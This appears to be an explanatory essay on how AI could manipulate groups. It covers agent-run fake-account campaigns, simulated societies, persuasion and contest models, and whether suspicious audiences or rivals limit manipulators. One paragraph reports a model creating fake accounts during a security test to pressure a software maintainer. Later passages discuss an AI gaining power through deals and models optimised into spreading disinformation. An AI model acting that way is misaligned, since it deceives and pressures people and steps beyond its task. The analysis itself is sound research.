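The farmers deciding about a new seed show how large this effect could be. Suppose each farmer's evidence is right 60% of the time, and a newcomer with no evidence of her own hears ten of them recommend the seed. If they formed their opinions independently, the odds that the seed is good are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so she can be 98% sure. If one operator runs all ten accounts, she has heard at most one opinion and should be no more than 60% sure. The swarm gains its influence because she mistakes one operator for ten people, a mistake that a single persuasive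 chatbot can't produce.

Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms are designed and governed. The events they could cite in 2025 were more modest, such as deepfakes and invented news outlets in 2024 election campaigns in several countries. They also mention Russia's attempt to influence Americans through Twitter in 2016, before modern AI. 1% of users saw 70% of that material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

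Schroeder and colleagues use that case to show how cost and slowness limited operations that relied on human staff. AI can remove those limits, but it would not automatically widen the reach of the material, nearly all of which went to a small part of the audience. More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks for Africa, still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

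### Accounts run by agents

Something close to a swarm had appeared by then. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation from September 2026, describes four campaigns that used AI agents to open fake accounts and post about politics. American officials and security researchers traced one campaign to the Chinese state, one to the Iranian state and two to private companies in Israel. They said it was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of such a campaign.

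| Campaign | What the accounts did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state | Posed as ordinary people in large American cities and posted against the Republican Party | Nearly 80,000 followers |
| IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv | Posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election | "Not very successful" at increasing engagement, by its co-founder's account |

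Officials called the campaigns crude. IntelEye denied trying to influence anyone and described its work as defensive research. IntelEye's co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. He had a reason to play down the results. But the Iranian figure doesn't establish much influence either, because followers may scroll past a post or already agree with it.

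Other operators have been slower to adopt agents. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, which uses the company's own data, estimates that China and Russia each had 5,000 to 11,000 active fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The number of accounts did not grow much, and they posted about half as often by the end. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skill to create accounts with agents, or X may be good at stopping them.

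AI has made propaganda easier to produce without making it less convincing. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people who read samples from both periods found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Early campaigns had little reach. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Several used the AI to reply to their own posts because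 nobody else was replying.

Some operators who struggle to attract readers use other people's audiences. OpenAI found that an Iranian operation had invented journalists who offered false stories to news outlets around the world, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes*. An editor who accepts such a story gives the operation readers that a new account would take years to attract.

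Opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who helped track a Russian campaign's false stories about Ukraine's president as they spread through social media and into people's Google searches. Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and seldom try to change what they believe. A survey of opinions would miss that kind of effect on a group. The study examined Russian propaganda, not what AI adds to it.

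In all these campaigns, a human client wanted the fake accounts, but an AI system has also created some without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had created fake accounts during a security test in July and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted. The case shows that a capable system can fake popular support when this helps with a task, even if it has no plan to steer a society.

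### Simulated publics

Testing a swarm on a real country would be unethical, so some researchers use simulated societies. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network in which language models played 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 campaign operators. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no operators. They scored attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10.

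| Aim of the campaign | Movement towards the aim, compared with no campaign |
|---|---|
| Raise trust in Russia | 0.13 |
| Raise support for eating insects | 0.13 |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.34 |

The results were consistent enough across runs to be statistically significant. But nobody's mind changed, and the simulated users did not decide for themselves how far to move. Whenever a user saw a relevant post, the software changed that user's score by a formula:

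movement = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model judged how persuasive the post was, which side it supported and how confident the judgement was. The researchers chose the update rate and the other rules in advance. Suppose a post scores 0.5 for persuasiveness and 0.8 for confidence, the user's trust in its source is 0.5, the personal and repetition weights are both 1, and the update rate is 0.1. The user then moves by 0.02 points. With an update rate of 0.2, the user would move by 0.04 points.

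The simulation can therefore show how a campaign's posts reach people under given rules, but how far the posts move people depends on numbers that nobody has measured in a real population. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulated network also had no rival campaign, so it cannot test the counter-argument, which relies on rivals.

The simulation can still inform how observers look for campaigns. The simulated users' attitudes to Russia and to eating insects moved by the same amount, but they posted roughly three times as often about Russia. If real people behave similarly, an observer who judged a campaign's success by how much people talked about its subject could be badly wrong. The Russian operations that try to change the conversation would mislead that observer in the opposite direction, by producing plenty of talk but little change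 in belief.

### AI agents in groups

Laboratory groups fall between a single conversation and a whole society. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published a version of Centola's naming game in which every player was a language model. The models picked from a fixed list of names, and the whole population soon settled on one, as Centola's human groups had.

The researchers also found that a population could lean towards one name even when its models, tested alone, had no preference. Testing each model separately would therefore not have predicted what the group would do. A large enough committed minority could overturn the convention, as it had among people, but the number needed varied greatly with the model and the existing convention.

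This is direct evidence that AI agents can change a group's convention, but the group consisted of other AI agents. The result will matter more as people leave more of their dealings to such agents. If shopping assistants or trading systems settle on conventions among themselves, a manipulator might change those conventions without persuading any people. The result doesn't show how many AI agents it would take to change a convention among people, who may care about it for reasons that any scoring rule would leave out.

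Simple bots have changed the behaviour of human groups in at least one large experiment. In a 2017 study, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis put about 4,000 people into networks of 20, where each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. In some networks, bots took three of the positions. When the bots sat in central positions and occasionally chose at random, the groups typically solved the puzzle in less than half the time. The bots' random moves led people to change choices that suited them but blocked a solution for everyone. They also changed how the human players behaved towards each other, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

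Those bots helped people get what they already wanted. It is harder for bots to influence a group when they work against some of the players. In the voting game that Stewart and colleagues ran, the stubborn bots changed few votes but were much better at preventing the group from reaching any decision. Neither experiment used modern language models, which could argue with the other players as well as make moves.

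### From one person to many

In large randomised experiments, talking to an AI changed individuals' stated opinions and how much of a small bonus they gave away. Researchers have no comparable experiments in which an AI changed an election result, a norm or the course of a bank run. The evidence on groups comes from campaigns that reached real audiences without a control group, and from controlled simulations that had no real audience.

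The individual results can't fill this gap because the experiments measured each person separately. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how far an AI moved the person it was talking to, but not whether anyone else then changed their mind. The number of other people who follow might be large or close to zero. In the seed market, one paid farmer usually misled the whole village, while in Granovetter's simulated crowds of friends and strangers, the riot usually stopped after the first person. An AI that won over that one person in each group would therefore have a lot of influence over the village and almost none over the crowd.

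## What changes when the audience expects to be manipulated?

Most of the crowds described so far were unaware that anyone was trying to steer them. The farmers thought the first refusals were genuine, and the readers of the news site didn't know researchers were adding votes. A public that expected such tricks might respond differently, which would limit a manipulator even if no rival campaigned against him.

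Granovetter's model gives each person in a crowd a fixed threshold, so the crowd responds to the same input in the same way every time, and a manipulator only has to find the input that produces the outcome he wants. Economists usually model people as strategic actors, who ask why something is happening and act differently when the answer changes. After repeated attempts to manipulate them, such people may work out what the manipulator is trying to do and respond differently.

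### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this point about the models that governments used to choose economic policies. The models had the form

y(t + 1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y describes the economy, x is what the government does, e is chance, and θ is a set of numbers for how people respond, such as how much of their income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past records and held it fixed when they simulated new policies. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore θ.

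One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanent inflation. In Lucas's model, producers make more when they think the price of their own product has risen relative to other prices. Suppose a baker finds that bread sells for 10% more than she expected. She can't tell whether people want more bread or all prices have gone up. If the two causes have varied equally in the past, she attributes half of the rise to demand for bread and bakes as if its relative price had risen by 5%.

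A government can therefore raise output with surprise inflation, but not for long. If inflation runs at 10% every year, the baker expects it and bakes no more than usual. If the government keeps surprising her, her response weakens because she learns that general prices are erratic. Once the variance of general prices is four times that of the demand for bread, she attributes only a fifth of any surprise to demand, so she responds to a surprise 10% rise in her price as if demand had raised it by only 2%.

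The same could happen to the planted upvotes that raised a comment's score by 25%. Those readers trusted the scores, and the effect might shrink if planted votes became common. Lucas thought people usually adapt slowly, so economists who kept revising θ as it drifted could still forecast well in the short term. A manipulator might have time to start a bank run before depositors learned to distrust photographs of queues, but a campaign lasting years would give its targets more time to learn.

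Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell citizens their plans. A covert manipulator can't reveal his plans, so once people start guessing what they are, he has to guess what people have guessed.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's aim

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a persuader can still influence a rational audience that knows exactly what he wants. A rational audience here is one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. In their example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows his method, and the law requires him to report the result honestly.

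With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with a method that catches every guilty defendant but also points to three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

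A report that points to guilt is right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions out of 100. Before reading a report, the judge thinks guilt is 30% likely, and her beliefs after reading the reports must average to that figure. With 60 convictions they do, because she thinks guilt is 50% likely in those cases and 0% likely in the other 40. If she convicted 70 people, each with at least a 50% chance of guilt, the average would be at least 35%. To find the largest share of cases in which a persuader can get his way, divide the audience's starting belief by the belief it needs before it acts. If depositors think there is a 5% chance that their bank is failing, and would withdraw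 their money at 20%, a persuader can make them withdraw it at most a quarter of the time.

The judge neither gains nor loses from these investigations, since she decides 70 cases correctly, as she would have by acquitting everyone. But she can protect more of the innocent by demanding better evidence. Matthew Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for her as a correct verdict is good, she needs to be 75% sure of guilt to convict, and the cap on convictions falls to 0.3 / 0.75, or 40%. The prosecutor must also know her standard precisely. If he aims for 50% and she requires 51%, his reports are all too weak and he gets no convictions.

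The assumption that the manipulator reports honestly works in his favor. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can't do better with the same rational audience under any other kind of communication, including one in which he can lie freely. A prosecutor who could say anything would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines cases in between, such as a central bank whose reports a political leader can sometimes dictate. Suppose the prosecutor can sometimes rewrite a report, and the judge knows how often but not when. If the prosecutor can rewrite up to three reports in seven, he can still get 60 convictions by making the honest reports more accurate. Above that rate, a report of guilt is too likely to be false, and the judge acquits everyone.

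The cap applies to each person's beliefs, but a group's decision can exceed it. Suppose three jurors decide by majority, and the prosecutor gives each a separate private report. He tells all three the truth about the 30 guilty defendants. For 45 of the 70 innocent defendants, he tells two jurors that the defendant is guilty, rotating the pair so that he misleads each juror 30 times. A report of guilt to any one juror is still right half the time, but the jury now convicts 75 people instead of 60. With a very large jury, the number approaches 90.

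This works only if the jurors vote on their own reports without considering what the others have heard. If they compare reports, any disagreement shows that the defendant is innocent, and they convict only the 30 guilty. An AI that talks privately with each voter is in a similar position to this prosecutor, so voters might protect themselves better by comparing what it told them than by each becoming more sceptical.

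### Suspicious farmers

Whether a manipulator succeeds by paying farmers to refuse a good seed also depends on what the other villagers suspect. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) analyzes how rational people should respond when some of the choices they see are fake. The fake agents in the paper always buy a product, but the same reasoning applies to farmers who always refuse a seed.

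Suppose each farmer's own evidence is right 60% of the time, and everyone thinks each earlier farmer had a 50% chance of taking the manipulator's money to refuse the seed. The chance of seeing a refusal is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the seed is bad, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is good. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the seed is bad by 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. For a farmer who doesn't suspect manipulation, each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5.

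| Refusals in a row | Odds that the seed is bad, if nobody suspects | Odds if everyone suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.31 |
| 3 | No new information | 1.49 |
| 4 | No new information | 1.71 |

Good news from a farmer's own plot counts 1.5 in favor of planting. She ignores it only after two refusals in a row if she suspects nothing, or four if she is suspicious. Two paid refusals therefore no longer stop a suspicious third farmer from planting if her own plot did well.

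Suspicion has a downside, because the farmers can't tell which refusals are honest and must discount them all. The next table gives the chance that the village settles on the wrong choice. A farmer who finds the evidence evenly balanced now follows the evidence from her own plot instead of flipping a coin, which lowers the risk when there is no manipulator from 37% to 31%.

| What is happening | Refuses a good seed | Plants a bad seed |
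|---|---|---|
| No paid farmers, no suspicion | 31% | 31% |
| Half are paid, nobody suspects | 84% | 6% |
| Half are paid, everyone suspects | 38% | 35% |
| No paid farmers, but everyone suspects half | 3% | 81% |

When the farmers' suspicion is accurate, it undoes most of the damage. A manipulator who has bought off half the village raises the chance that it rejects a good seed by only seven percentage points. But the farmers also make more mistakes about bad seed than they would in an honest village, because they give less weight to warnings from farmers who really did get bad results.

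Mistaken suspicion is far worse. In the last row, every refusal is honest, yet the village plants a bad seed 81% of the time because it mistakes most warnings for tricks. A seller of bad seed could get this result by convincing people that his critics were fake, without paying any farmer to plant the seed.

A small number of fakes can even backfire. In Poojary and Berry's model, if the farmers know that a tiny share of them are paid to refuse, the chance of refusing a good seed falls from 31% to about 26%. A farmer who plants is certainly honest, so one planting now slightly outweighs one refusal. After one of each, one more planting is enough to start a cascade of planting, whereas without fakes it would take two. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, found that adding fakes could also backfire when some of the other fakes worked for the opposite side.

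These figures hold only if the villagers know how many farmers are paid. On a social network, users may have little idea whether 5% or 50% of the accounts praising a product are fake. A manipulator could therefore gain by hiding how many accounts he runs, or by exaggerating how many his opponents run.

### Manipulation that fools nobody

Manipulation can continue even when the audience sees through it, which economists call signal jamming. Suppose every restaurant in a town buys 50 fake reviews. Diners know this, so they subtract 50 from each total and judge every restaurant correctly. But if one restaurant stopped buying reviews, diners would still subtract 50, and it would look worse than it is. So all the restaurants keep buying fake reviews, even though the reviews deceive nobody.

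*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains why managers might harm their own companies even when investors expect it. Managers can raise this year's profits by giving up investments that would pay more later, such as better service to clients. Investors can't see exactly what a manager has given up, but they expect some of this and adjust for it when they judge the company's profits. A manager who refused would report lower profits, and investors would conclude that the company was weaker than it is.

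In Stein's model, managers give up investments until the last pound gained this year costs

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πa / r)

pounds next year. Here r is the return shareholders require, π is the share of their stock that managers are about to sell, and a is the weight that investors give to the latest profits when they forecast future ones. Suppose r is 10% and a is 0.2. Managers who plan to sell nothing will make any investment that returns more than 10%. If they plan to sell a tenth of their stock, they will turn down investments that return as much as 46%. The share price is accurate throughout, but the company is worth less than it could be.

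When exaggeration becomes cheaper, people can end up spending more on it. In the model in *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), a sender pays (c / 2) × b² to exaggerate by an amount b, so each further exaggeration costs more than the last. If each unit of exaggeration is worth β to him, he stops at b = β / c and pays β² / (2c). If β is 1 and c falls from 1 to 0.1, he exaggerates ten times as much, and his total cost rises from 0.5 to 5. *Truth and Deception* shows that this total grows without limit as c approaches zero. If the sender also bears some cost for misleading people, the audience becomes almost perfectly informed as c approaches zero. By this reasoning, if AI made fake reviews much cheaper, restaurants could end up spending more on them in total.

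The diners can correct for fakes only because every restaurant buys the same number. If half the restaurants bought 100 fakes and the rest bought none, diners who subtracted the average of 50 would overrate the restaurants that cheated and underrate the others. An AI that could fake popularity far better than anyone expected would benefit in the same way, even if everyone knew there was some fakery.

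### When people don't see it coming

All these limits depend on the audience knowing roughly what the sender is doing. If the judge wrongly believes that the prosecutor's reports are always accurate, the prosecutor can get all 100 defendants convicted by calling them guilty.

Real people also don't face a problem as simple as the judge's, which has two possibilities with known probabilities. When Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* applied Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI, one reader replied that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. Experiments suggest that people notice manipulation, but not reliably. In Velez and colleagues' study, users whose assistant dropped hints about basic income became somewhat more likely to call the assistant biased. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, people who heard a larger share of false claims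 were hardly more suspicious than the others.

Someone can also reason well about a product and still misjudge the seller. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them hides their faults for a while, as beautiful graphics and easy early levels might in a mobile game. The user knows that glossy products exist, but she doesn't realise that the platform can tell which ones will seem glossy to her, because it has watched similar people use them.

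Suppose half of all games are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy, meaning that their faults don't show at first. A player is initially 50% sure that a game is good. She plays for a while and finds no faults. Out of 100 games, that would happen with the 50 good ones and the 25 glossy ones, so she becomes 67% sure. If a good game is worth £1 to her, the platform can raise its price from 50p to 67p. But the platform chose a glossy game, which is worth nothing, because it knew she would reason this way. Her reasoning would have been correct if the platform had picked the game without knowing whether it was glossy.

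This knowledge harms users if the gloss lasts a long time, because the platform then earns more from glossy games. Users end up worse off than if the platform knew nothing about them, and a wider choice of games can add to the harm by giving the platform more glossy ones to pick from. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns more by guiding people to good games, and its data helps them. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of this work, treats users discovering and correcting their mistake as equivalent to the gloss wearing off quickly.

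Acemoglu and colleagues note that a fully alert user could make the platform's extra knowledge useless. She would assume she was being manipulated whenever the platform offered anything other than the product that already looked best to her. But she would also turn down a good product the platform found for her, just as the suspicious farmers ignored honest warnings. The researchers leave open whether manipulation would persist once people got used to what platforms know.

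Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) gives some reason to expect people to be wary. It argues that an untrusted stranger should have few easy ways to change how someone acts in important matters, because our ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have suffered for it. Barnes proposed a demanding test of AI persuasion. Someone learns in advance that an AI may lie and show fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person ends up trusting it more than other sources.

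She thought it would be easier for an AI to win trust over months, as a companion or an assistant. An assistant could be right about everything the user can check until the user relies on it for things they can't check. Suspicion gives less protection here, because a good record is a sensible reason to trust someone. But the record covers only what the user could check, and a patient manipulator would make sure to be accurate about those things.

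### Offers that survive suspicion

An AI may not need to deceive people to influence them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. This also works on an audience that expects to be manipulated, because people who check will find that the action is in their interests.

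A persuader who deals with one person will soon run out of offers that benefit both of them. Someone who knows what many people want can arrange exchanges among them and take a share of the gains, as a market maker does between buyers and sellers. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried little formal power. Senators often had committee seats that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap, so they got seats they valued more and owed him favors. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators took these deals even though they disliked and distrusted him.

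Binder argues that an AI could arrange deals for far more people, search through many more possible trades and solve some of those people's problems itself. Each deal could bring it more information and access, which would help it find the next one. Because this relies on persuasion rather than manipulation, people who learned to recognise every manipulative trick would still be exposed to it.

Each person can have good reason to accept such a deal, and all of them can still regret the combined result. Suppose an AI offers each of 100 people a deal worth £10 to them, but every deal gives the AI a little more power, which costs each of the 100 people 20p. Accepting earns a person £10 and adds only 20p to their losses, so everyone accepts. Each person then gains £10 but loses £20 from the 100 deals together, which leaves them £10 worse off. Anyone who refused alone would be even worse off.

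Suspicion can't solve this problem, since nobody is mistaken about their own deal. A common rule might. Countries ban the sale of votes, for example, even though both buyer and seller would agree to it. But people would have to see the danger and agree on the rule before the AI had enough influence to block it. Binder thinks competing AIs might limit each other's power by offering better terms, but he doubts that the competition would stay even, because an AI that found slightly better trades could use the proceeds to extend its lead.

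## Why would rival manipulators cancel one another out?

A wary audience limits a manipulator only if it has a fair idea of what the manipulator is doing. The argument from rivals depends less on the audience, because the resistance comes from other people who want a different outcome.

Rivals can "cancel" a manipulator by wiping out his gain or by restoring the outcome the group would have reached without any manipulation. The restaurants that each bought 50 fake reviews did both, though they wasted money on the reviews. In the voting game where bots helped both parties equally, neither party gained anything, but the group stopped reaching decisions.

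### Two candidates, one office

Economists often model such struggles as contests, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effective effort. Gordon Tullock introduced the standard form in 1980, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys later versions.

Suppose two candidates for mayor each value the office at V. The manipulator spends x on influencing voters and his rival spends y. Because the manipulator has better AI, each pound he spends does as much as a pounds of his rival's. His chance of winning is

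p = ax / (ax + y)

On average he gains pV − x, and his rival gains (1 − p)V − y. Each keeps spending until one more pound would add only a pound to expected winnings:

- for the manipulator, aVy / (ax + y)² = 1
- for the rival, aVx / (ax + y)² = 1

Both conditions can hold only if x = y, so each candidate spends aV / (1 + a)², whichever has the better AI. The manipulator wins with probability a / (1 + a). If the office is worth £1 million to each candidate, the results are as follows.

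| Manipulator's advantage (a) | His chance of winning | Each side spends | His average net gain | Rival's average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50% | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| 2 | 67% | £222,000 | £444,000 | £111,000 |
| 10 | 91% | £83,000 | £826,000 | £8,000 |

Both sides spend less as the contest becomes more lopsided. The weaker side sees little point in spending much, so the stronger side doesn't need to either. Low spending may therefore mean that one side is far ahead.

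When two candidates have equal tools, each wins half the time, just as they would if neither spent anything. But together they spend half of what the office is worth. Neither can safely stop, because a candidate who spends nothing is sure to lose to one who spends something.

An advantage matters less when luck plays a larger part. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square root of its effective effort, a manipulator with an a-fold advantage wins with probability √a / (1 + √a). A tenfold advantage then wins 76% of the time instead of 91%.

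The voters may also have a preference of their own. If they would elect one candidate 80% of the time without any campaigning, that preference works like a fourfold advantage. Two candidates with equal tools spend equal amounts, so their campaigns cancel out and the favourite still wins 80% of the time. But Corchón shows that this doesn't hold for three candidates. If their chances without campaigning were 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, campaigning changes them to 43%, 43% and 14%. The weakest candidate has the least to gain from each pound and so spends less, which widens the others' lead.

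### Do more rivals help?

If the manipulator faces k rivals who each want the office for themselves, its equilibrium probability of winning is 1 − k / (ka + 1). With nine rivals, this is (9a − 8) / (9a + 1).

| Manipulator's advantage | Against one rival | Against nine rivals | As the number of rivals grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | Close to 0% |
| Twofold | 67% | 53% | 50% |
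| Tenfold | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Extra rivals help a great deal when all the contestants are equal, but hardly at all when one is far ahead. The rivals are competing for the same prize, so each has less reason to spend as more join. Against a manipulator with a twofold advantage, a lone rival spends £222,000, but nine rivals spend only about £50,000 each, or about £450,000 in total. The manipulator spends £250,000 and still wins more than half the time.

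Whether rivals cancel out a manipulator therefore depends more on how closely their tools match his than on how many rivals there are. If he has a tenfold advantage over one rival, adding eight more weak rivals lowers his chance of success by about one percentage point, while giving the original rival tools half as good as his lowers it by 24 points.

The model also assumes that nobody runs out of money and that all the rivals aim their efforts at winning. Real rivals may direct some of their effort at hurting each other. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) give the example of opposition parties that fail to coordinate and then attack one another as well as the incumbent.

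When ten equal contestants compete for an office worth £1 million, they spend £900,000 between them. The manipulator's average net gain falls to £10,000, or 1% of the prize.

Such equality would most likely come from a market in which every side can hire the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build and control the best systems would then have significant leverage over these contests. A company could decide many contests without campaigning itself by quietly giving one side a better version.

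### A draw that changes the public

The contest model covers a single election and treats every pound spent as the same kind of effort. Over time, two evenly matched rivals can change the public even if neither gains an advantage over the other.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. For example, a government might value a policy enough to pay for a shift of at most ten percentage points. If 55% of the public opposes the policy, the government moves opinion to an even split, which is enough to get its way in this model. If 61% oppose it, the government gives up.

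A single elite with no rival tends to keep opinion near an even split, because it may want a different policy next year and a divided public is easy to sway. If two opposed elites take turns in power, the other side can easily sway a divided public too, so each has some reason to push opinion out of its opponent's reach, in this example to 61% or more in its own favour. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions. Over many years, neither side necessarily gains an advantage, but the public may never return to the opinions it would have held if left alone. Easier persuasion could leave the public either more divided or less divided.

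Rivals may also match a manipulator by copying its methods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences and recorded the side effects.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in the content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

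If every candidate improved in this way, their gains in vote share would cancel out, since the shares always add up to 100%, but voters would hear more disinformation from all sides. The audiences were simulated, so the size of these effects among real voters is unknown.

### When the victims have more to lose

Manipulation often destroys value as well as transferring it, so its victims stand to lose more than the manipulator gains. Becker (1983) applied this idea to lobbying in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*. A subsidy usually costs taxpayers more than it benefits the recipients, because people change what they make and buy to avoid the tax or collect the subsidy. Economists call the difference a deadweight cost. The higher it is, the less the recipients lobby and the more the taxpayers push back.

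Suppose a group can take money from the public, and that taking £10 million costs the public £11 million, taking £20 million costs it £24 million, and taking £40 million costs it £56 million. Each pound of the first £10 million costs the public £1.10, while each pound of the last £20 million costs it £1.60. So the more the group takes, the more reason the public has to resist the next pound.

This limits the group's subsidy but doesn't eliminate it. In Becker's model, the result also depends on how efficiently each group turns its resources into pressure, so a group that is good at lobbying, as a manipulator with better AI would be, can keep some of what it takes.

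The contest model gives a rough idea of how much a larger stake helps. If the manipulator stands to gain V₁ and his rival stands to lose V₂, the manipulator's chance of winning is aV₁ / (aV₁ + V₂), where a is how many times more effective his tools are than his rival's. If he stands to gain £40 million and his rival stands to lose £56 million, he wins 42% of the time with equal tools and 88% of the time with a tenfold advantage. With that advantage, the odds are even only if his rival stands to lose ten times what he stands to gain.

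Some harms are that lopsided. A speculator might make £1 million from a run that costs a bank's depositors and borrowers £100 million. If the victims acted together and in time, even a speculator with a tenfold advantage would have only a 9% chance of success. But most victims of a bank run don't know each other, and a run can be over in days.

### Rivals who can prove things

Rivals can do better than putting in more effort if they can show the audience that the manipulator is wrong. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the old idea that the truth comes out when interested parties compete to influence a decision. In their model, information is verifiable, so a party can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

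Suppose a council must decide whether to allow a casino, and the developer and a residents' group both have all the figures on traffic, crime and jobs. Each figure helps one side, and that side will publish it. The council therefore sees all the figures, even if it had no idea which ones existed and never wondered what either side was hiding.

The argument requires the two sides' interests to be sufficiently opposed. If the site is contaminated and the residents hope to sell their own houses nearby, neither side will mention it. A council that knew a contamination survey existed could ask why nobody had produced it, and infer that the site was contaminated. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally protect a naive or poorly informed decision maker unless the parties are opposed enough or she is trying to advance their welfare. In other settings, she needs both competing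 sources and scepticism.

Opposed parties can also reach the truth when neither knows it at the start. Suppose a defence lawyer joins the judge and prosecutor from the earlier example and, like the prosecutor, can commission honest public tests.

1. The prosecutor's reports point to 60 people, half of whom are guilty, and the judge is ready to convict them all.
2. The defence commissions a test that confirms the guilt of one of the 60 and reveals nothing else about the others. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty. That is 49%, just under the judge's standard, so she acquits all 59.
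3. The prosecutor now wants another test to separate some of the guilty from those 59, and the defence will want to answer that one as well.

As long as the judge is unsure about anyone, one side can gain from another test. So in the only equilibrium, she learns everything and convicts exactly the 30 who are guilty. This is better than the original outcome, because with no investigation she would have acquitted everybody.

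*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives a condition under which competition is sure to help in this way. Whatever the others reveal, each party must be able to add exactly enough information to reach any more informative result that all of them could produce together. When this condition holds, competing parties can't reveal less than they would by colluding. If they also have access to the same tests, adding another party can't make the least informative equilibrium less informative.

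One of their examples shows what can happen when the condition fails. Two firms each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half of all patients always buy whichever drug looks better for them. The other half buy that drug only if they think it more likely than not to work well. Each firm chooses whether to let patients find out if its own drug would work well for them. The table gives the share of patients who buy from each firm.

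| | Firm B hides | Firm B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A hides | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Firm A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Both firms would sell more if both revealed the information. But each firm sells more by hiding it, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. The firms would tell patients everything if they colluded. If each firm could test the other's drug, each would expose its competitor, and patients could learn the truth about both.

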